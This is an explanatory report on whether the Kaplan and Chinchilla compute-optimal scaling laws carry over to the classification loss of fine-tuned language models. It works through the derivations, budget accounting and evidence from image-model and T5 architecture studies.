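# Do compute-optimal scaling laws hold for the classification loss of fine-tuned models?

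## What the two scaling laws say and what fine-tuning adds

Compute-optimal scaling laws are empirical rules for dividing a fixed amount of training compute between the size of a language model and the amount of text used to train it. The two best-known versions come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Both teams looked for the division that minimises pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. People who want a model for a narrower job, such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, can fine-tune it, which means training the pretrained model further on a smaller set of labelled examples. They can then judge the result by its classification loss. Does the division of compute that minimises pretraining loss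 also minimise classification loss after fine-tuning?

### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their text averaged 1.4 tokens per word. Model size, N, is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model. During pretraining, the model processes a large body of text in batches, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the model's predictions. D is the number of tokens the model processes during pretraining.

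Both teams studied decoders, models that predict each token from the tokens before it. The other common design, the encoder, learns to fill in masked tokens from the context on both sides. Many classifiers use encoders, so a rule derived from decoders may not apply to them.

The loss is cross-entropy. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The pretraining loss is the average over a large held-out sample, measured in nats. Spreading probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. Hoffmann and colleagues used the smoothed training loss instead of the loss on a held-out sample, reasoning that a model trained on mostly fresh text has had no chance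 to memorise it.

In a power law, one quantity varies as another raised to a fixed power, the scaling exponent, so every doubling of the input multiplies the output by the same factor. Kaplan and colleagues found that when neither data nor training time was in short supply, loss was proportional to N to the power −0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore reduced the loss by about 5%.

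Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to make a prediction for each token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to change the parameters takes about 4N more, so training on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND operations. For a fixed C, doubling the size of the model halves the number of tokens it can process. The compute-optimal split is the choice of N and D that gives the lowest loss for that C.

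### Two answers for the same budget

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit. They concluded that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on about 1.9 times as much text. The developer would stop training early, at a loss about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. Kaplan and colleagues also estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

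Large models followed this pattern for the next two years. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and estimated the optimum in three ways.

In their first method, they trained each model size four times, with runs of different lengths, and recorded the loss throughout each run. At each of 1,500 levels of compute C, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size N and token count D. Fitting power laws to those points gave N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50.

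The second method uses isoFLOP curves, which plot final loss against model size for runs that all used the same number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs). Each curve forms a valley because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest have seen too little text. The team drew nine curves, for budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, fitted a parabola to each, and took the model size at its lowest point as optimal. The exponents were 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for tokens.

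For the third method they fitted one formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale because even a perfect model could not always predict which of several reasonable words comes next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite training. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

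Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the best split, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point, a 1% larger model and 1% more text would lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for N, the optimal model size grows as C to the power β/(α + β), and the optimal token count as C to the power α/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues report exponents of 0.46 and 0.54, respectively. E drops out of the calculation, so adding a constant to the loss does not move the optimum. Changing α or β does, so a different loss could have a different best split.

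All three methods find that model size and training tokens should grow at nearly the same rate as compute increases. The familiar figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the sizes and token counts they predict, mainly from the first two methods. The first method pairs a model of 1 billion parameters with 20.2 billion tokens, and one of 10 billion with 205 billion. The third method, a fitted formula, differs at large scale. For a model of 67 billion parameters, it gives 4.1 trillion tokens, while the first method gives 1.5 trillion.

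The team tested the prediction against a model it already had, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. With roughly the same compute, the team trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 per parameter. According to the formula, Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Its size penalty is 0.052 and its data penalty is 0.251, for a predicted loss of 1.993. Chinchilla's size penalty is higher, at 0.084, but its data penalty is lower, at 0.163, which brings the predicted loss down to 1.937.

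Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every subset of the Pile, a large collection of text sources. Hoffmann and colleagues urged some caution about this comparison because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which made its training data more likely to include the test passages. A smaller experiment tested their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues more directly. For 10^21 operations of training, the optimal model size was 4.68 billion parameters under Kaplan's rule and 2.86 billion under Hoffmann's. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower final loss.

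### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the two laws differed because of the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so their shorter runs ended before the rate had come down.

That turned out to explain only a small part of the discrepancy. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then changed the set-up one step at a time. They used more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives the exponent *a* in N ∝ C^a after each step. It starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then got 0.73 by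 correcting for batch size, the amount of text processed between updates to the model.

| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each model size, constant learning rate | 0.518 | 0.497 |

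The last layer of a language model converts its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving that layer out of the count understates compute by about 10% for the larger models in the study and about 90% for the smallest, which distorts the whole trend. Kaplan and colleagues also fixed the length of warmup, the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero, so small models with small compute budgets needed extra tokens to complete it. They fixed the batch size at about half a million tokens, so the small models received only a few hundred parameter updates.

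Each of these faults distorts results most at small scale, and together they changed the slope of the fitted line. After correcting all of them, Porian and colleagues obtained exponents close to 0.5 and optimal ratios between 11 and 22 tokens per parameter. They used no learning-rate decay in the last step. The exponent moved from 0.86 to 0.52 without any change in the data or the basic architecture, so it depends heavily on the training procedure, and fine-tuning has its own training procedure.

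### Where the prescription stands now

The rule that model size and training tokens should grow roughly equally has held up well for pretraining loss. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differ from those implied by its listed architectures by up to 15.2%. They refitted the formula using three ways of counting parameters, and the optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. They then deliberately corrupted the counts. Multiplying every model's size by the same factor changed the optimal ratio but kept it steady across compute budgets. The ratio drifted with compute when they added the same number of parameters to every model or introduced an error that grew or shrank with model size.

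The figure of 20 tokens per parameter holds less consistently across training setups. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) trained more than 500 models on filtered and unfiltered web text and found that pretraining loss was best at 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, with no clear trend as compute grew. One reason to expect such differences is that the original estimate came from a particular model family, optimiser, tokenizer and data mixture, as *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cautions when using the rule. The tokenizer matters because it determines how much text each token holds. According to *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), the optimal number of bytes of text per parameter stays nearly constant, so a tokenizer that packs more bytes into each token lowers the optimal number of tokens.

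Researchers still disagree about whether the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters is constant. Two papers analyzed the same newer set of training runs, known as Farseer, and reached different conclusions. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives isoFLOP curves from the runs and finds that the optimal model size grows as C^0.5, which implies a fixed ratio. *Skaling* (2026) estimates that the ratio falls as compute rises. For 2 × 10^25 operations, ten times beyond the data, it projects 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while a Chinchilla-type formula gives about 380. A safer benchmark for a study of classifiers is therefore the pretraining optimum of the same model family, measured on the same data. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is only a rough guide.

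Developers deliberately depart from the rule by overtraining, which means pretraining on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. Overtraining wastes some training compute but yields a smaller model, and the usual motive, given in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), is that a smaller model costs less to run. Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, an example in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) surveys 257 pretrained models and reports a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for conventional models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, and about 6,800 for those below 1 billion. Someone who downloads a small model today to fine-tune it will almost certainly get one far from the compute-optimal split.

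### Turning a language model into a classifier

Suppose an engineer wants to separate spam from legitimate email. The pretrained model computes a long list of numbers at each token position in a message, and its last layer turns that list into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The engineer replaces this layer with one that has two outputs, one per class. The new layer starts from random values, so at first the classifier does little better than chance.

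Training then resumes on messages that people have labelled. The new layer takes the numbers at one position, commonly a special opening token in an encoder or the final token in a decoder, and produces a score z for each class. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, with the probability of class k equal to e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^z over all the classes. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability on the true label. It may adjust the whole model or only the new layer. The amount of labelled data, F, is separate from the pretraining tokens D and usually smaller by many orders of magnitude.

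Finally the engineer runs the classifier on n labelled messages kept out of training. The classification loss is the average over them:

classification loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(true label of example i)

Pretraining loss has the same form, but its irreducible part comes from the many ways a sentence can continue, whereas in classification it comes from examples whose label cannot be determined from the text. For a clear-cut task, the irreducible part of the classification loss may be close to zero. The scales also differ, since an even guess between two classes gives a loss of 0.69 nats, compared with 10.8 for an even guess over the vocabulary.

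Fine-tuning also leaves many choices to the engineer. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* builds classifiers to pick out useful web documents by adding a two-class output layer to pretrained language models. It uses about 50 trial runs to choose the number of training steps, the learning rate and its schedule, and whether to freeze the base model. The classifier with 85 million parameters reached 79.8% accuracy on validation data, and the one with 302 million reached 82.4%. These figures are accuracies, as in much of the published work on fine-tuning, and the losses cannot be calculated from them.

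A calculation with two held-out examples shows why. With two classes, a classifier is right whenever it puts more than half its probability on the true label. Classifier A gives the true labels probabilities of 0.90 and 0.40. It gets one example right and one wrong, for an error rate of 50%, and its loss is (0.105 + 0.916)/2 = 0.51. Classifier B gives both true labels a probability of 0.51. It gets both examples right, for an error rate of zero, but its loss is 0.67, almost a third higher than A's.

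The gap arises because the error rate depends only on whether the probability assigned to the true label is above one half, while the loss depends on how far that probability is from one. Assigning the true label a probability of 0.40 gives a loss of 0.92 nats and assigning it 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6 nats, but both count as one error. The split of compute that gives the most accurate classifier may therefore differ from the split that gives the lowest classification loss.

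### What the two papers measured beyond pretraining

Kaplan and colleagues tested their models, without further training, on books, Wikipedia and general web text as well as on the kind of web page the models were trained on. The loss on the other sources was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell in parallel with the loss on the original source. It depended almost entirely on that original loss, and hardly at all on how long the model had trained. They call this transfer, although the task was next-token prediction on every source. They left open whether a lower loss also brings better results on "relevant language tasks", which they said would be important to investigate.

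Hoffmann and colleagues also compared Chinchilla with Gopher on 150 evaluations: 20 of language modelling and 130 of tasks such as exam questions, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. For these tasks they report benchmark scores, mostly the percentage of correct answers. The models answered from a prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples, and were not fine-tuned for the tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage and so is a classification task in form, Chinchilla scored 83.7% and Gopher 79.3%.

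These results support the idea that a lower pretraining loss brings better performance on other tasks, but they do not establish a scaling law for fine-tuned classification loss. They measure accuracy under prompting, and they compare only two models at one compute budget. That comparison can show that one split of compute between model size and training data beats another, but not which split is best or how the best split changes as compute grows. The paper mentions fine-tuning only twice, noting that a smaller model takes less compute to fine-tune and that AdamW, the optimiser used for Chinchilla, gave better results after fine-tuning than the older Adam.

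Later work gives some reason to expect the compute-optimal configuration to depend on how performance is measured. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* fits the Hoffmann formula separately to ten benchmarks, using the models' loss on the correct answers without fine-tuning, and finds a slightly different compute-optimal configuration for each. Porian and colleagues list the exclusive focus on pretraining loss as a limitation of compute-optimal scaling research, including their own. They write that fine-tuning small models would be one way to address this, but that it may disrupt the clean patterns seen in pretraining, possibly because the results are so sensitive to training settings.

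## What it would mean for the laws to carry over

Whether the scaling laws carry over to fine-tuned classifiers depends on what "carry over" means. For models fine-tuned in the same way on the same labelled data, it could mean any of four things:

1. More scale helps. A larger model, or one with more pretraining tokens, has a lower classification loss.
2. The improvement is predictable. Classification loss follows a curve that researchers can fit to small models and extend to large ones.
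3. The exponents match. Classification loss falls with N and D at the same rates as pretraining loss.
4. The best split matches. The N and D that minimise pretraining loss for a given C also minimise classification loss.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute needs to know whether the split between model size and training data that minimizes pretraining loss also minimizes classification loss after fine-tuning. Evidence that scale helps, or even that the scaling exponents match, is not enough to establish this.

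Loss can fall with every increase in compute and still be hard to predict. Suppose a team trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and gets classification losses of 0.62, 0.60, 0.41, 0.40 and 0.15. Each model improves on the last, but nobody could have forecast the fifth result from the first four. Real results are often irregular too. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data relating pretraining loss to performance on other tasks. They found a close fit to a linear scaling law (after transforming the scores) in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. However, they studied task performance rather than the classification loss of fine-tuned models, and a poor fit can also mean that performance got worse with scale.

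### How the exponents set the split

In the Hoffmann formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the loss for a fixed C is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Putting C/(6N) in place of D turns this condition into N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) × (C/6)^β, and taking the root gives the best split in full:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The two exponents add up to one because N times D must equal C/6. The numerator of the exponent for model size is β, the exponent for data, because the best split keeps the two penalties in a fixed proportion, so they have to shrink together. If β is large, a little extra text shrinks the data penalty a lot, which leaves more of the added compute for a larger model.

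With Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent for model size is 0.28/0.62, or 0.45. A developer with 100 times the compute should therefore build a model about 8 times larger and train it on about 12.5 times as many tokens. The loss penalties for limited model size and limited data then both fall to 49% of their earlier values.

If classification loss followed the same formula with the same α but with β = 0.14, extra pretraining text would reduce the data penalty only half as fast. The exponent for model size would be 0.14/0.48, or about 0.29, so with 100 times the compute, the optimal model would be about 3.8 times as large and trained on about 26 times as many tokens. A developer who followed the pretraining rule would build too large a model and train it on too little text, and the error would grow with compute.

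| | α | β | Growth in N for 100 times the compute | Growth in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss, fitted values | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.0 times | 12.5 times |
| Classification loss, hypothetical | 0.34 | 0.14 | 3.8 times | 26 times |

*Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) fits a law of this kind to models trained on written representations of molecules and finds the opposite ordering, with β larger than α for every representation. Its recommended number of tokens per parameter therefore falls as compute grows. This result is for the models' validation loss and involves no classifier.

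Even if the exponents matched, the best split between parameters and tokens could still differ, because G also depends on A and B. When α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α) at every budget. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that with exponents of about 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A. If classification loss had the same exponents but A and B were equal, the best ratio would be one token per parameter, twentyfold lower at every budget, even though model size and data would grow at the same rates under both laws.

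### The argument for using the same split

There is a simple argument that the pretraining split is best for classification as well. It has two premises. The first is that, for a given C, the compute-optimal split (N*, D*) has the lowest pretraining loss L of any split. The second is that, once the labelled data and the fine-tuning procedure are fixed, classification loss is an increasing function g of pretraining loss and depends on nothing else about the model. It follows that the same split minimises both losses. The proof takes two lines:

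L(N*, D*) ≤ L(N, D) for every split that costs C.

Since g is increasing, g(L(N*, D*)) ≤ g(L(N, D)) for every such split.

Most people would accept the premise about pretraining loss, at least for a model family in which someone has measured the optimum, so the argument depends mainly on the premise about g. Kaplan and colleagues found something like it when they tested models on other kinds of text, and *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites later work to say that downstream performance is largely a function of loss, not of size or compute.

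The argument holds as long as g is increasing, even if it bends or jumps, because all that matters is which model is best among those that use the same compute. If g jumps, the improvement in classification loss may be impossible to predict from small models, but the best split will still match.

The best split of compute can also be the same for both losses when their exponents differ. Suppose classification loss were the square of the reducible pretraining loss, L − E. With 100 times the compute, optimally split, L − E falls to 49% of its earlier value, so classification loss would fall to 24%. Classification loss would have twice the exponent. But squaring positive numbers does not change their order, so the split with the lowest pretraining loss would still have the lowest classification loss.

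Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, work out a more general case, in which one loss is a shifted power law of another:

second loss = K × (first loss − E)^κ + E′

Here E and E′ are the irreducible parts of the two losses. The transformation multiplies both α and β by κ, which cancels out of β/(α+β). It also changes A and B without changing G, so the optimal model size is the same for both losses at every budget. The derivation uses a formula close to Kaplan's, with an added irreducible term, because the Hoffmann formula does not keep its form when its penalties are raised to a power. *Skaling* reaches the same result for a formula that raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k, where changing k alone "rescales the loss but leaves its minimizer unchanged".

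Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested the idea by training 528 models, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on six datasets ranging from English web pages to computer code. They paired models of the same size and token count trained on different datasets. The fitted values of κ ran from 0.88 to 1.13, and the optimal model size at each budget was roughly the same across the datasets. This is good evidence that a split can stay the same when the exponents change. However, these were all pretraining losses, and the team expected the result to fail if the architecture or the training algorithm changed. Fine-tuning changes the training data, the objective and usually the output layer.

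### How the argument can fail

The conclusion no longer follows if model size or pretraining tokens affect classification loss other than through pretraining loss. For example, classification loss might be g(L) + h(N), where L is pretraining loss and h is the direct effect of model size N. At the bottom of an isoFLOP curve, the slope of L is zero, so a slightly larger or smaller model has almost the same pretraining loss. The slope of classification loss there is therefore the slope of h. Unless h is flat at that point, the developer can get a lower classification loss with the same compute by moving away from the pretraining optimum.

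How far the best model size for classification is from the best size for pretraining depends on how strongly model size directly affects classification loss. Suppose, for illustration, that classification loss changes one for one with pretraining loss, except that each doubling of model size lowers classification loss by a further 0.007 nats. With a budget of 10^21 operations and Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted constants, the best model for classification would be about 18% larger than the best model for pretraining. If each doubling lowered classification loss by a further 0.05 nats instead, it would be about 3.3 times as large.

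Pretraining tokens can have a direct effect too, and it can cancel the direct effect of model size on the optimal split. If the combined direct effect depends only on N × D, it is the same for every split that uses compute C, so the optimum does not change. The optimum changes only when a 1% increase in model size and a 1% increase in tokens have different direct effects.

There is evidence of both kinds of effect. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models on artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible pretraining loss. Among models that had nearly reached it, larger models and models trained for longer classified more accurately. But *Overtrained language models are harder to finetune* reports that extended pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Neither finding is a measurement of classification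 loss, but both suggest that downstream performance depends on more than pretraining loss.

The argument also weakens if g goes flat, so that a lower pretraining loss stops improving the classifier. An easy task such as spam filtering might reach this point early. The pretraining optimum would still be one of the best splits, but many others would be equally good. With the same fitted constants and 10^21 operations, the lowest possible pretraining loss is 2.33. Suppose that, for some task, any pretraining loss below 2.5 gives the same classification loss. Then every model between about a tenth and about ten times the optimal size would do equally well, provided it used the whole budget. The developer could choose the smallest, which would be the cheapest to run.

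A flat g also makes any direct effect more important, because when pretraining loss no longer matters, even a slight direct advantage for larger models decides which split is best. In an experiment, the apparent optimum could instead be due to random variation between fine-tuning runs.

### Three ways to count the budget

So far C has meant pretraining compute. Some studies of fine-tuned models count something else, and their "compute-optimal" results then answer a different question.

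A study with a pretraining budget compares models pretrained with the same compute, 6ND, and fine-tunes them all in the same way. A developer can use its results to decide how to divide pretraining compute between model size and data for a model that will end up as a classifier. This question is the direct counterpart of the one Kaplan and Hoffmann asked, and the argument about g applies to it.

A study with a fine-tuning budget counts only the compute used after pretraining, which is roughly 6N for each labelled token processed, including repeats, if the whole model is trainable. Someone who can download pretrained models can use the results to choose a model size and an amount of labelled data. Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) do this for particle physics in *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*. They pretrained every model for 200,000 steps, regardless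 of size, and measured the best split of fine-tuning compute between model size and data. They used a true classification loss, for sorting sprays of particles into ten classes. But the D in their formulas is the amount of labelled data, which this report calls F, so their exponents can't be used to work out how many pretraining tokens a classifier needs.

A fine-tuning budget may not have a best split in Hoffmann's sense. Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, fine-tuned five sizes of the encoder BERT to match search queries with passages, using 5,000 to 320,000 labelled pairs. They measured retrieval loss, a cross-entropy for picking the right passage out of a set. The lowest loss during training was close to 100 × N^(−0.161) × U^(−0.206), where U is the number of distinct labelled pairs. The compute needed to reach that loss grew as N^0.494 × U^0.923.

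The penalties for size and data multiply here, whereas in the Hoffmann formula they add. If we hold compute fixed and substitute for U, we are left with a single power of N, so the loss has no minimum at an intermediate size and keeps falling as the model grows. Per unit of fine-tuning compute, increasing model size was about 1.46 times as effective as adding labelled pairs. Fu and Zhan's comparison of two actual runs was consistent with this. A model with 86 million non-embedding parameters reached a loss of 0.690 with about 20,000 pairs, while one with 26 million parameters reached 0.720 with about 40,000 pairs and nearly the same fine-tuning compute.

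The advice to take the largest model available makes sense only because someone else has already paid to pretrain it. Fu and Zhan note that the cost of pretraining "is usually not charged to the downstream fine-tuning budget". If both models had been pretrained on the same number of tokens, the larger one would have taken 3.3 times as much compute to pretrain.

When a single compute budget covers both stages, we have to choose how much to spend on each as well as how large a model to build. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) divides a budget between general pretraining and further pretraining on specialised text, and finds that the best share for the general stage changes smoothly with model size. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the later stage is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding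 good answers, and its best share grows with the total budget. Neither study trains classifiers. The budget can also include the compute used to run the finished model, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* finds that including it changes the best pretraining split.

For an ordinary text classifier, the combined budget is nearly the same as the pretraining budget. If a model with 1 billion parameters is pretrained on 20 billion tokens, fine-tuning it for three passes over 10,000 messages of 200 tokens each adds 6 million tokens, or 0.03% of the pretraining compute. Fifty trial runs to find good settings would bring that to 1.5%. None of these budgets includes paying people to label the data, which is usually the main expense of labelled data.

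The LessWrong discussion *how do scaling laws work for fine tuning* shows how easily the budgets get mixed up. It concerned a paper in which researchers adapted pretrained models to new tasks by changing only 0.1% of their parameters. The poster asked whether this amounted to training a network 1,000 times smaller, which would need about 1,000 times fewer training steps.

Rohin Shah guessed that the answer was mostly yes, but pointed out that the full model still has to be pretrained with the usual amount of compute. Charlie Steiner objected that changing a few parameters still means running the whole network on every example. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that each example still takes 6N operations, but said fine-tuning would need only 0.001D examples. On his figures, fine-tuning takes a thousandth as much compute as pretraining, and the two together take 6.006ND operations. He and Shah could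 both be right, because Kokotajlo was counting only the compute for fine-tuning, while Shah was including pretraining. Neither total shows which N and D the developer should have chosen for the pretrained model.

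## Does lower pretraining loss give a better classifier?

The case for using the pretraining split on a future classifier rests on the premise that classification loss depends only on pretraining loss when the labelled data and fine-tuning procedure are fixed. If so, a model with a lower pretraining loss should make a better classifier, and two models with the same pretraining loss should make equally good classifiers, even if one is much larger or trained for much longer.

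Experiments that change only the model size are a weak test of whether lower pretraining loss gives a better classifier. Larger models usually have lower pretraining losses, so if they also classify better, either the lower loss or the size itself could be the cause. Comparisons between models with nearly equal pretraining losses are more informative, but there are fewer of them, and most use accuracy or benchmark scores instead of classification loss.

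### Image models that kept improving

Some of the best evidence for the premise comes from work on images that measured classification loss itself. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained decoders to generate pictures. They shrank about 100 million web images to 32 × 32 pixels and turned each one into a sequence of 3,072 tokens, one for each red, green and blue value of every pixel. The models learned to predict each value from the ones before it, as a language model predicts words.

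To turn these models into classifiers, the team removed the output layer, averaged the last layer's activations over all the pixels, and fed the average into a new layer. They then fine-tuned every parameter on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which they also shrank to 32 × 32 pixels. As a control, they trained the same architectures on classification alone, starting from random parameters.

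Pretraining made almost no difference to the small models but helped the large ones a great deal. Large pretrained models learned the task faster than small ones and reached a lower classification loss. Without pretraining, large models overfitted the training images and did worse on new ones.

The classification loss of the pretrained models followed a pure power law in model size, and so did their error rate. Classification loss kept falling, with no sign of a floor, at sizes where pretraining loss was levelling off. The team's fitted formula for pretraining loss is 2.20 + (N/63)^(−0.13), where N is the number of parameters. It gives 2.41 nats per token for a model with 10 million parameters and 2.36 for one with 100 million, a drop of only about 2% for a tenfold increase in size.

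This fits the premise quite well, because the reducible part of the pretraining loss, the part above 2.20, still fell by about a quarter over that range. If the reducible loss and the classification loss are both powers of N, then the classification loss is a power of the reducible loss, which leaves the best split unchanged. Henighan and colleagues conclude that a lot of the information needed to recognise objects lies in the "last few bits" of pretraining loss. They also suggest that pretraining may help by protecting the classifier from overfitting.

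However, the experiment can't separate the effect of lower loss from that of larger model size, because the two changed together. The team also trained each model as close to convergence as practical, instead of comparing models that had used the same compute. In another experiment, closer to the comparison we need, they trained models of different sizes to solve mathematics problems and tested them on problems harder than any in training. Models with the same training loss did about equally well, whatever their size. This result supports the premise, although the experiment involved no fine-tuning and no classifier.

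Results are less uniform across language tasks. Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) found that fine-tuned models followed scaling laws on some of these tasks but not on others.

### The shape of the model matters

The clearest early evidence against the premise came from text models. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) pretrained and fine-tuned more than 200 versions of T5, Google's encoder-decoder model, ranging from 5 million to 30 billion parameters. They pretrained each one to fill in missing stretches of web text, over about 524,000 updates.

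The team then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 17 tasks. Most came from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two benchmark collections of mostly classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The mixture also included SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The team reported benchmark scores rather than classification losses. For pretraining, they reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss and so ranks models in the same order as the loss.

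They were particularly interested in the shape of a model. A developer can spend the same number of parameters on many narrow layers or on a few wide ones. Kaplan and colleagues had found that this choice barely affects pretraining loss, and Tay and colleagues confirmed it. After fine-tuning, though, the shape mattered a lot. They illustrate this with two models:

| Model | Layers in encoder and in decoder | Width of feed-forward layers | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
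|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL12-XXL | 12 | 65,536 | 85.1 | 76.5 | 88.1 |
| NL32-XL | 32 | 16,384 | 86.9 | 79.9 | 89.5 |

NL12-XXL, the shallow, wide model, had the better perplexity but scored lower on all three benchmarks. A developer who picked the model with the lower pretraining loss would have lost 3.4 points on SuperGLUE. The team used these findings to design deeper, narrower models, which had half the parameters of the standard T5-Base, matched it after fine-tuning, and trained 40% faster.

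Two models with the same N and D, and nearly the same pretraining loss, can make classifiers of different quality, which complicates the search for a best split. Anyone who compares model sizes at a fixed budget also has to choose a shape for each size. If the larger models are also deeper, they may do better because of their depth, and it will seem that classifiers need larger models than the pretraining rule gives.

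Tay and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar size. They accept that a general trend may hold over a very wide range of sizes, since a tiny model is unlikely to beat a very large one, however well designed. But they argue that in practice developers compare models of similar size, and that choosing among these by pretraining loss can lead to the wrong model.

### Different architectures with the same loss

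A year later, much the same team tested the other prediction, that models with equal pretraining losses should make equally good classifiers. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, pretrained and fine-tuned over 100 models from ten architectures. All of them had the same tokenizer, the same pretraining text and the same number of updates, and the fine-tuning tasks were the same as before. Three of the models reached a pretraining loss of 1.61:

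| Model | Parameters | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Large | 738 million | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Funnel Transformer XL | 2.9 billion | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer XL | 2.9 billion | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

The Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, uses attention to let each token draw on the others. The Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it passes through the encoder, and the MLP-Mixer replaces the encoder's attention with a simpler way of mixing tokens. Both had the same pretraining loss as the Transformer and were about four times as large, but they scored about 10 and 19 points lower on SuperGLUE, respectively. Tay and colleagues point out that SuperGLUE tasks generally require an encoder to compare one piece of text with another, which some architectures are poorly equipped to do.

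Lower loss even went with worse results in ALBERT, an architecture that saves parameters by using the same ones in every layer. As the team enlarged it, its pretraining loss fell from 2.36 to 2.28 and then 2.20, while its SuperGLUE score dropped from 62.0 to 57.2 and then 54.1. Their version also shared parameters between the encoder and the decoder, which they think may partly explain the worse results.

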